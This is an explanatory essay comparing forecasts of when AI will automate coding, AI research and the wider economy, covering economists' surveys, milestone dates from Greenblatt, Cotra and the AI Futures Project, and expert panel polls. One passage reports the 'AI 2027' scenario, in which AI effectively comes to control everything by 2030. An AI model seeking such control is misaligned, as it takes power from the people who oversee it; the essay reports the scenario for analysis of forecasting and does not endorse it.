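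Powerful AI's lack of a body also limits broad automation. Suppose people do 40% of the economy's work through computers and 60% in person. Powerful AI takes over all the computer work, and the people who did it move into the remaining jobs. If each product still needs the same mixture of work, output can rise to at most 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 times its old level. Over ten years, that would add about five percentage points to annual growth. This would be exceptionally fast, but growth would then fall back unless robots or new inventions had begun to raise output in the physical jobs.

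Erdil and Barnett's argument therefore challenges Amodei's picture of a country of geniuses doing research more than it challenges the conclusion that AI would transform the world. It adds a second way that transformation could happen, and the two could reinforce each other if AI research produced cheap and capable robots.

### How quickly people would adopt it

Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology", meaning that it will spread as electricity and other powerful technologies did. They still expect its effects to be on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about their work, Narayanan writes that the transformative effects will come "over decades".

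*What will be left for us to work on?* divides the process by which AI changes work into four stages. Developers improve the models, companies build products from them, early users try the products, and organisations then rearrange their work to suit the technology. The paper argues that the last stage is the slowest and has hardly begun, even in software engineering.

The switch from steam to electricity in factories shows why a new technology can take so long to have large effects. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, owners at first replaced the engine with an electric one and kept everything else, which didn't work well. The big gains came from putting power wherever a machine needed it and arranging the building around an assembly line. Owners also had to hire and train workers differently, and it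 took them about 40 years to work all this out.

Narayanan sees a similar pattern in software. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. Engineers also decide what to build, and they test, maintain and answer for what they release. AI hasn't reduced this other work and may have added to it.

Reliability is another obstacle. An AI agent with a success rate of 70% might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so an employer can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, which makes it useless for important work that nobody checks. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose greatly, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

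Powerful AI would presumably be more reliable, since Amodei compares it with a smart employee who can work alone for weeks. Unlike an electric motor, it could also help with the reorganisation by drawing up the new plan, rewriting the old software and training the staff. New companies could organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. These differences are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, but managers, regulators and customers would still have to agree to the changes.

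The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks people use slow adoption as an excuse for what AI can't yet do. In his early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he argues that AI should be easier to take on than a new employee. It can read all of a company's internal messages in minutes, and a company that has tested one copy can hire as many more as it likes. Yet employers around the world still pay people more than $50 trillion a year.

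Amodei replied that adoption would be "fast, but not infinitely fast". His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which an individual can start using almost immediately. Start-ups adopt it months before large companies, whose lawyers and security staff have to approve it. Leaders of large companies also have to decide that it is worth the money and explain to managers how thousands of developers will use it. He thought large companies were nevertheless adopting it much faster than they usually adopt new technology.

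He also told Patel that after powerful AI exists, AI companies might take one or two years to earn trillions of dollars in revenue, and conceivably five, though he doubted it would take that long. Medicine could take longer. Health services needed about a year and a half to get COVID-19 vaccines to the public, and polio still survives in a few remote places 50 years after a vaccine became available.

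Anthropic's spending suggests that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, takes the delay between powerful AI and its economic effects seriously. He said that if the company bought a trillion dollars' worth of computing power for 2027 and its revenue then grew one year later than expected, it would go bankrupt. So it was buying much less, although he had a hunch that powerful AI was only a year or two away.

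The gap between Amodei's forecast of a few years and Narayanan's of a few decades is smaller than it looks because they are forecasting different events. Revenue of $3 trillion a year would be less than 3% of the world economy. Companies could pay that much for AI that fits into their existing ways of working, long before they reorganized around it. Narayanan expects the full transformation only after they reorganize.

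Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about inventions, because the economy involves so many human constraints. He hopes that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He calls 20% annual growth in developing countries a "dream scenario" rather than the default outcome. If AI ended most diseases and doubled the human lifespan, the change might be transformative under Karnofsky's broad definition even with ordinary economic growth.

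### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people to suppose that AI had become extremely capable and then forecast American economic growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of very accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

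Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the "moderate" one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the "rapid" one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, write prize-winning books and control robots that help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. The scenarios did not cover how widely people would use AI.

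The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows how fast each group thought the economy would grow in that scenario between 2045 and 2049. The range runs from the respondents' typical 10th-percentile forecast to their typical 90th-percentile forecast.

| Group | Median forecast of annual growth | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
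| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Public | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The experts' forecasts amount to growth of around 4% a year, compared with 2.4% in 2025. After 20 years at 4%, the economy would be about a third larger than after 20 years at 2.5%. That is a big difference by ordinary standards, but 4% growth is far below the 10% or 30% a year that people have proposed as signs of transformative AI.

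Slow adoption can't easily explain such modest forecasts. The rapid scenario describes AI in 2030, so people would have had 15 to 19 years to adopt it. The scenario also includes capable robots, which powerful AI doesn't require. Most respondents must therefore have expected adoption to take several decades, or expected bottlenecks and regulation to hold back growth even after AI had spread. But the scenario doesn't mention millions of copies of the AI, so some respondents may have imagined much less AI labour than Amodei does.

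Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will improve. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes their supporting finding that disagreement about capabilities accounts for only 5.2% of the variation in forecasts. The figure is small partly because respondents expected similar growth in all the scenarios. Someone who thinks even the most capable AI would raise growth by only one percentage point will forecast similar growth however soon they expect that AI to arrive.

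The survey is better evidence of what experts believe than of what would happen. Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted finished it, and most of those who did thought the future they were imagining was unlikely. Many economists relied on how earlier technologies had affected growth. That is sensible for AI that resembles those technologies, but it assumes that AI that can replace most workers would affect growth in the same way, and whether it would is the main question. Some AI experts forecast growth of more than 10% a year.

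Economic theory is compatible with both views. Karger and colleagues describe models in which growth keeps accelerating once machines can do both research and production. They also report that Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. Powerful AI would meet that condition only once there were enough robots for it to control.

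## How one forecaster's dates differ between milestones

When one person forecasts dates for several milestones, the evidence and general outlook stay the same, so the gaps between the dates come from the definitions and from what that person believes about the steps between the milestones. When two people forecast different milestones, their dates may also differ because the people have different evidence or outlooks. In 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and the forecasters at the AI Futures Project all published dates for several milestones.

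### The order to expect

These forecasters usually expect automated coding first, then automated AI research, AI at expert level in all cognitive work, AI production without people, and finally visible worldwide change. Most of this order is a prediction and doesn't follow from the definitions.

Coding comes first because a computer can check much of it and because AI companies have put more effort into it than into any other skill. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin warns against assuming that automating coding is most of the way to automating research. Coding is one part of AI research, and it takes up a shrinking share of staff time as AI does more of it. Wiblin thinks the messy, long-running parts of the job could be automated many years after coding.

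Greenblatt tested early-2026 models on both kinds of work. He gave AI agents two huge software projects, each of which might take 3 to 30 person-years, and one hard AI research problem, all with results that were easy to check. On the software, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On the research problem, they made between a few days and a little over a week of progress, mainly because they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, since the research problem was to improve something people had already optimised well. Even so, the difference is large enough to explain why someone might expect automated coding years before automated research.

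Going from automating AI research to automating all cognitive work could take months if automated researchers quickly improve AI in every other field, or years if those fields need data that nobody has collected. AI production also needs machines that can mine, build and repair, so it depends on how fast factories can make robots. Visible worldwide change comes last because people have to adopt what AI makes possible. It could start earlier if AI below expert level spread widely.

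### Greenblatt's and Cotra's dates

Greenblatt's dates are in an appendix to Redwood Research's spring 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). In the post, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

For AI research, he uses a version of Cotra's parity test. AI reaches parity when the leading AI company would lose less by firing everyone who can program or has done machine-learning research than by going back to the AI of 2020. He gives this a 30% chance by the end of 2028, and his median date is early 2031. He also considers a stricter test, under which firing all those people would slow progress by only about 5%. That has perhaps a 26% chance by the end of 2028.

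Greenblatt also applies the parity test to the AI supply chain and war together. This milestone covers all the work of maintaining and improving AI, from mining and construction to research on materials and robots, and all the work of winning wars, such as strategy and logistics. It requires fully autonomous manufacturing, although he allows a brief period for people to convert existing robots and factories to new uses. His median date for this milestone is late 2034.

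Greenblatt's median date for TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is in the middle or second half of 2034, about three and a half years after his median for research parity. Automated Coder is the point at which a leading company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's April update, Greenblatt described his dates as close to those of the project's Eli Lifland, but somewhat earlier for Automated Coder and later for TED-AI.

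The table sets these medians beside Cotra's and those that Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo gave in April.

| Milestone | Greenblatt | Cotra | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Shortly before mid 2030 | – | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| AI research parity | Early 2031 | Early 2030 | – | – |
| TED-AI | Mid to late 2034 | – | About July 2029 | Somewhat before Greenblatt's |
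| Parity in the AI supply chain | Late 2034 (including war) | Mid 2032 | – | – |

Greenblatt's dates for these milestones span more than four years. If someone asked him when AGI would arrive, he could reasonably say 2030 or 2034, depending on which milestone they meant.

Cotra's dates are closer together. In early 2026 she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she expected AI to reach adequacy in AI research, meaning it could make at least some progress alone, within a couple of years. She expected parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy, at which human researchers only get in the way, within one more year. Her median for parity in AI production is only about two and a half years after her median for parity in research.

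| Level | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | By about 2028 | No later than mid 2032 |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid 2032 |
| Supremacy | Within about a year of parity | No earlier than mid 2032 |

The limits for adequacy and supremacy in production follow from her date for parity. If losing the people would hurt output less than losing the AI, some output must remain without the people, so parity always implies adequacy. Supremacy implies parity as long as losing the AI wouldn't raise output.

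None of these dates is reliable to the month. Greenblatt moved his dates noticeably later within one week just by thinking more. He still gives precise numbers because he suspects that having to round them would make his forecasts slightly worse.

### Why the gaps between medians look too long

Greenblatt warns that subtracting one milestone's median date from another's overstates the expected delay between them. His medians for research parity and TED-AI are about three and a half years apart, but his median for the delay between them is about one and three-quarter years if research parity arrives before 2035.

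This happens because each step has a small chance of taking very long. Suppose milestone A will take 2, 4 or 12 years, each with a probability of one third. Once A arrives, B takes another 1, 2 or 6 years, again with equal probability and whatever happened before. The median wait for A is 4 years and the median delay from A to B is 2 years. B's total wait has nine equally likely values:

3, 4, 5, 6, **8**, 10, 13, 14, 18 years.

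The median for B is 8 years, which is 4 years later than the median for A, even though the median delay between them is only 2 years. A long wait at either step is enough to make B late, so B has more ways to be late than A does.

Greenblatt also expects that if AI research is automated early, progress will be fast afterwards. If research parity came in mid 2028, he would expect a shorter wait for TED-AI than if parity came in 2034. A government that sees parity arrive early should therefore expect less time before TED-AI than the gap between his two medians suggests.

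Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives a wide range of estimates for the time between an AI that could take over a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks and one that could take over all of them. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave about a 10% chance that this period would last under three months, 25% under a year, 50% under three years and 80% under ten years. The period is long partly because it starts at 20% of tasks, well before the Automated Coder milestone.

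### The AI Futures Project's model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts milestones from automated coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks). It predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. This feedback loop can therefore affect when the first milestone arrives, as well as how quickly later ones follow.

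In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. Both also moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. They said the main reason was rapid progress in coding agents.

A reader asked Kokotajlo's team whether a roughly 50% chance of TED-AI by July 2029 meant that AI could by then design a complex machine with hundreds of parts as well as an expert mechanical engineer. The team said yes, and gave the same answer about designing and programming a robot that could win a university competition, if someone else did the physical work perfectly.

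The project's August update, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead, changed the dates only slightly but added new ways to forecast Automated Coder. The original method extrapolated METR's time horizons, the task length at which AI succeeds half the time, but nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

The new method that the AI Futures Project prefers uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* the uplift at Automated Coder and *d* the time in which the excess doubles, then

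time remaining = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5 months. The excess must grow 19-fold, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This simple calculation gives about May 2028.

The date for even this fairly well-defined milestone depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff estimated in an April survey that AI made them four times as productive at coding, which gives a date of about September 2027. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downward. That value would move the date to spring 2030, about two and a half years later.

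A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his inputs for it.

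The three forecasters then adjusted the model's results by hand. Kokotajlo moved Automated Coder one month earlier. By August his median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away, or early 2029 at the latest. Lifland put Automated Coder later than the model did, because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. Halstead thought the model was too confident, and lowered the probability of Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60% and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Halstead's median is therefore still before 2030.

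All these August dates assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down, for example. Suppose Automated Coder has an even chance of arriving by mid 2028 on that assumption, but there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out by then. The overall chance by then is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the overall median is later. Before August, the forecasters had not agreed on this assumption, and while some made it, others may not have. Small differences between their April and August dates could therefore be due to the clearer question as much as to any change of mind.

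Greenblatt's dates rest on slightly different assumptions. He includes ordinary regulatory obstacles but mostly leaves out aggressive policies to slow AI down, and he says this may be a mistake.

Evidence since August mostly favours earlier dates. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, a much larger speed-up than Greenblatt had expected for the year. But automated research still looks some way off at other companies. In October, FutureSearch gave a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing its warning thresholds for AI research before the end of 2027. Google DeepMind listed both thresholds, one for automating this research and one for accelerating it, as not reached by Gemini 4 Argon. FutureSearch's forecast also depends on Google DeepMind reporting the crossing, which it might not do even if the capability existed.

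### What shortens the gaps

The main reason to expect short gaps is that AI could speed up its own development. Suppose the work between automated AI research and TED-AI would take human researchers six years. If automated researchers progress three times as fast, it would take two years, and if they progress ten times as fast, about seven months.

Greenblatt's reconstruction of what Anthropic seemed to expect puts the milestones extremely close together. In late 2025 he worked backwards from the company's prediction to the progress that would have to come first. In his reconstruction, AI automates research engineering, the work of building and running experiments, about three months before powerful AI arrives in March 2027. It automates AI research as a whole in February. If the work left at that point would take people two years, automated researchers would have to finish it in about a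 month, at 24 times the human pace.

Greenblatt did not expect this to happen. In a piece for Redwood Research, he wrote that he expected AI in early 2027 to make research engineering at the leading companies perhaps about twice as fast. He also expected it to succeed more often than not at tasks that would take a full working day for a skilled engineer who works at the company but knows little about the particular task. Such AI could help researchers a great deal while leaving all the important decisions to them.

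Another extreme case is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In it, coding automation comes early in 2027 and superintelligence about a year later. In *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland describes the scenario's "industrial explosion" in 2028, when robots build more robots. By 2030, in one of the scenario's two endings, AI effectively controls everything. Countries hand over control partly because any country that refused would fall behind.

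The scenario's dates are earlier than most of its authors' medians. Lifland explained that 2027 was close to the year the team members considered most likely, but Kokotajlo's median was somewhat later by publication. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year usually comes before the median. In August the project estimated that real-world progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the scenario's one-year gap between automated coding and superintelligence would last 16 months.

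METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) suggests that the gaps between milestones could be short even with more cautious assumptions. The model's median date for AI to automate more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, two or three years later. AI's abilities may not improve by the same factor, because new ideas may become harder to find.

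### What lengthens them

One cause of long gaps is that what researchers call "taste", the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, improves more slowly than coding skill. Greenblatt thinks taste improves mainly through pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of text, except in fields where companies train it intensively by trial and error. He estimates that pretraining is improving perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall. In spring he thought that, at the current pace, AI was at least several years from matching the taste of top experts.

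AI may not need very good research taste to speed up research a lot. Greenblatt thinks much progress comes from fairly unexciting work, so very fast AI engineers with mediocre taste would already help greatly. People would have to supply the ideas, but AI could do months of work on a project alone. AI would then be close to the Automated Coder milestone, but AI research would still need people.

Halstead reports a more optimistic result from preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. The tests cover only tasks with checkable answers, where AI is usually strongest, so they are weak evidence about its ability to choose a whole research programme. Owen and Bye's experiment suggests that AI still lags well behind people in inventing new approaches.

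According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's expectations for the period after Automated Coder differ most in how quickly AI's research taste improves as models become more capable. Kokotajlo sets the number for this rate at 3. Lifland raised his from 2.1 to 2.3 in August after seeing the new tests, and Halstead uses 2.69. With a higher number, each improvement in AI makes the next one easier to find, so TED-AI follows sooner.

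Retraining also takes time. A better training method helps only after someone has used it to train a model. Suppose each new generation of AI takes nine months of research and three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times faster, a generation takes 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 months instead of 12, so progress is about three times faster. Even instant research would make it only four times faster unless training also became quicker. The AI Futures Project left this delay out of its model until August, and including it made very fast sequences less likely.

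Halstead suspected there were other unavoidable delays that nobody had thought of, so in a quarter of the simulations Halstead made the gap between Automated Coder and TED-AI at least six months. But the model also leaves out AI's potential to speed up chip design and production, which would shorten the longest gaps. To allow for that, Halstead gave the gap in each simulation a maximum of two years, five years, ten years or no maximum, with equal probability. An eight-year gap then had a one-half chance of staying at eight years, a one-quarter chance of shrinking to five and a one-quarter chance of shrinking to two.

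The gaps could become much longer if AI companies' computing power stops growing at the current rate. Greenblatt expects this growth to begin slowing within about three years, as chip factories reach their limits or investors become less willing to pay. One commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that today's AI mainly speeds up discoveries that were already within reach. On this view, an advance that people would have made in 2029 might come in 2028 with AI's help, but one they would have made in 2035 would still come in 2034 or 2035. A forecaster who thinks this even slightly likely will have a long tail of late dates, which pushes the medians for later milestones further apart.

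Physical production is the clearest source of delay for the supply chain. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) considers what would happen if robots could do most manual work. Demand would be almost unlimited, since billions of people do such work, but robots can't be copied like software. Companies would first have to build factories and find enough parts suppliers. Such limits are one reason Lee expects self-sufficient AI so much later than Cotra does.

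Experiments also slow AI research, because it needs large trial runs on scarce chips, although AI might get around this by learning more from small experiments. Slow medical trials delay visible change more than they delay any capability milestone, since an AI can match the best medical researchers before its first drug finishes a trial.

### Checking the dates against the rule

If reaching one milestone means another has also been reached, a single forecaster should never give the first a higher probability than the second by any date. A reader of Greenblatt's post thought his numbers looked wrong because Automated Coder was more likely than research parity in every year, and asked whether Automated Coder should come later.

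The numbers are in the expected order, although research parity doesn't strictly imply Automated Coder. At research parity, losing all the programmers and researchers would hurt the company less than losing its modern AI, and losing only the software engineers would hurt even less. But Automated Coder compares losing the engineers with losing the AI's help with coding, which is only part of what modern AI does. Research parity therefore implies Automated Coder only if most of the AI's value to research comes from coding. That seems likely at first, so Automated Coder should usually be the more probable of the two.

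TED-AI would similarly imply research parity if enough copies were affordable. A single slow and very expensive system could match every top expert and still be worth less to a company than its staff. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt all put TED-AI after Automated Coder, which is the right order if they expect TED-AI to be cheap enough to use. This order also helps identify the TED-AI date of July 2029 as Kokotajlo's. It is very unlikely to be Lifland's, because he did not expect even Automated Coder until mid 2030.

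Greenblatt gives TED-AI a higher probability than the supply chain milestone in the early years and a lower one in the later years. This is consistent because neither milestone implies the other. TED-AI needs no robots, and a highly automated economy could run on many robots with AI that is no better than skilled people.

When a reader noticed the crossing, Greenblatt explained that if TED-AI arrives early, progress has probably been fast, leaving little time to build robots. If progress is slow, factories can build lots of robots before AI matches the best experts. Whichever milestone comes first should soon bring the other, because very capable AI would quickly expand industry, and a fast-growing robot economy could pay for better AI. His medians for the two are therefore similar, though either could arrive first. He says these views could easily change, because there has been little serious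 analysis of how fast industry could grow.

None of these sets of dates gives a median for visible worldwide change, but the conditional rule gives a minimum probability for it. If a reader accepts Greenblatt's 50% chance of parity in the supply chain by late 2034, and thinks there is an 80% chance that fast worldwide growth would follow within three years, they must give fast growth at least a 40% chance by late 2037. Fast growth could also come before parity, if AI that still depends on human workers were enough to cause it.

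### Where powerful AI fits

Powerful AI should come after automated AI research and close to TED-AI. As Greenblatt reads the term, powerful AI must be able to carry on AI research with virtually no human help, do most remote white-collar work, and do most remote research in other fields. The last two would take longer to reach than the first unless the automated researchers were extremely fast.

Whether powerful AI comes before or after TED-AI depends on which part of Amodei's definition a forecaster emphasizes. Greenblatt takes the definition to require only that AI do remote jobs as well as the people who hold them, so powerful AI should usually come somewhat before TED-AI, which matches the top experts at virtually everything. Read literally, the interface clause requires AI to exceed the most capable people at all work done through a computer, which would probably put powerful AI after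 TED-AI. The requirement for millions of fast copies could delay powerful AI further if the first TED-AI were too expensive to run in such numbers.

Powerful AI could arrive well before AI production runs without people, because Amodei's definition only requires AI to control whatever robots already exist. If progress is slow, the order might reverse, with robots running most factories before AI surpasses the best novelists and film directors.

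Given these considerations, Greenblatt's spring dates imply a median for powerful AI after early 2031, probably around 2033 or 2034. The same reasoning gives a date around 2029 for Kokotajlo. Cotra's dates suggest the early 2030s, after parity in AI research and perhaps before parity in AI production, which she puts in mid 2032. None of the three gave these dates for powerful AI, and choosing between the weaker and stronger readings could move each date by a year or more.

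## Comparing forecasts made by different people

Two people whose AGI forecasts are decades apart may expect different futures or may be answering different questions. A survey that Grace and colleagues first published in January 2024 shows that a difference in the question alone can produce a large gap.

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. One random group estimated when AI would reach high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, and another estimated when it would reach full automation of labor, which covers every occupation. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

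| Milestone | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labor | 774 | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

These dates record what researchers believed in 2023, and some of those beliefs have turned out to be wrong. The researchers gave 33 of 39 specific tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, was among the few they expected to take longer. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list, about three years later.

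### Every task, but not every job

Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the surveyed researchers predicted it would come 69 years later. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't know what caused it.

Different people answered the two questions, but their average forecasts can still be compared. If everyone in a group follows the rule and thinks full automation is at least as likely by any given year as high-level machine intelligence, the group's averages must follow it too. The questions were assigned at random and each group had hundreds of members, so each group's average should be close to the average for all the researchers. Since the two averages break the rule, many researchers would probably have broken it if they had answered both questions, unless they took "task" to mean something much smaller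 than a job.

Only the question about tasks included the assumption that no major disruption would hold up science. That assumption favours an earlier date for tasks, but it can't explain much of the gap. The researchers gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037. Their figure for high-level machine intelligence by then must lie between 10% and 50%, and 30% is a reasonable guess. To cut 30% to 10%, a disruption would need a two-thirds chance of stopping progress before 2037, and few researchers can have believed that.

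A better explanation may be that some respondents had to consider particular jobs before dating full automation, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about a job that is hard to automate, they would probably give a later date for "all occupations". The later date isn't necessarily worse, since these respondents may have thought harder about the difficult cases.

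The form of a question affects forecasts even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents estimated the probability of high-level machine intelligence by given years, and the other half estimated when it would reach given probabilities. The first group put an even chance 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Two surveys of the same people could therefore differ by 17 years because of the question's form alone.

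### The panel of 2026

A more recent forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May, it asked them how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked in what year this would happen, if it did.

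For this question, AGI meant a commercially available AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

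The headline date of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. A person who held all the median expert's views would give AGI a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Since 50% is halfway between the last two figures, that person's unconditional median would be about 2057.

A footnote to the institute's summary describes AGI differently, as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, so anyone quoting the panel's dates should say which wording they mean.

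In the same survey, experts gave an average chance of 35% that by 2040 AI's effect on society would be at least comparable to that of agriculture. This is higher than the 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so 2050 should also not be read as the panel's date for AI to transform the world. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because one is an average and the other comes from medians. But they are consistent, since AI could transform the world while still failing at some office jobs.

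### Forecasting the panel's own votes

The panel's AGI question mixes a forecast about AI with a forecast about what the panelists will say. The pseudonymous writer titotal criticised an earlier question of this kind in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (LEAP is the panel). In 2025 the institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress in 2030. The average answer was 23%, and the institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

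To show why forecasting a vote differs from forecasting the event, titotal imagines someone who gives rapid progress itself a 23% chance. This person expects the panel to recognise rapid progress 90% of the time when it has happened, and to see it mistakenly 20% of the time when it hasn't. The chance that the panel's verdict is "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36, well above 23%. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

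The institute corrected its report but defended the method, because a forecast of "rapid progress" can't be scored until somebody decides whether it happened, and a vote settles that. Ezra Karger of the institute added that even a panelist who will always call progress rapid can give useful information by predicting what the other panelists will say. These are good reasons to ask about votes, but the institute could also ask people directly what they expect, as titotal suggested.

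The 2026 question avoids one of the earlier problems because it is about the probability of a majority instead of the size of a vote. But the answers still don't show when panelists expect AI to meet the two criteria. Panelists might expect their colleagues to take years to agree, especially since a sceptic could always look for one more occupation in which AI falls short. In that case, 2050 is later than the date they expect for the AI itself. If they expect colleagues to declare AGI too soon, 2050 is earlier than that date.

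Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the error, also objected that the slowest of the 2025 question's three scenarios already included household robots that could load a dishwasher. Such an ambitious starting point could have led people to expect faster progress. This objection doesn't apply to the AGI question, which has no scenarios to choose from.

### Company leaders and company staff

The leaders of Google DeepMind give much earlier dates. On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65% (Digg, 2026, *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*). Kanchwala reported in October that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029.

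Legg and Hassabis may not disagree. Legg's minimal AGI only has to match what people can typically do, while Hassabis's AGI needs the full range of human cognitive abilities. One person could expect minimal AGI in 2027 and Hassabis's AGI in 2029.

Hassabis and the panel, however, clearly disagree. A system with the abilities of the most exceptional people would outperform most professionals at desk work, so his standard is at least as high as the panel's. Yet he expects AI to meet his standard about twenty years before the panel expects it to meet its own. The panel's requirements on cost, commercial release and majority agreement could explain a few of those years, but hardly all twenty.

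Employees of AI companies also expect faster progress than the public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of responding Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. They surveyed 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August, according to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

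These percentages are shares of people, so they aren't directly comparable to Legg's 65%. If "expect" means "think more likely than not", then 91% of staff have a median date no later than 2030. The average probability across all staff could still be much lower than 91%. If that 91% each gave the discovery a 55% chance and everyone else gave it no chance, the average would be about 50%.

A Nobel-level discovery is also a much easier milestone than powerful AI, because one discovery in one field is enough. If mathematics counts, AI arguably reached it in November with the Riemann hypothesis, although Alpöge guided much of the work.

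In the Nobel question, both groups forecast the same event, and they largely agreed about what AI could already do, so their different answers probably reflect a real disagreement about the next few years. The answers about people's own jobs are harder to compare. More than half of the staff thought AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of American workers thought so about their own jobs. A programmer and a nurse who agreed completely about AI would still answer that question differently because their work is different.

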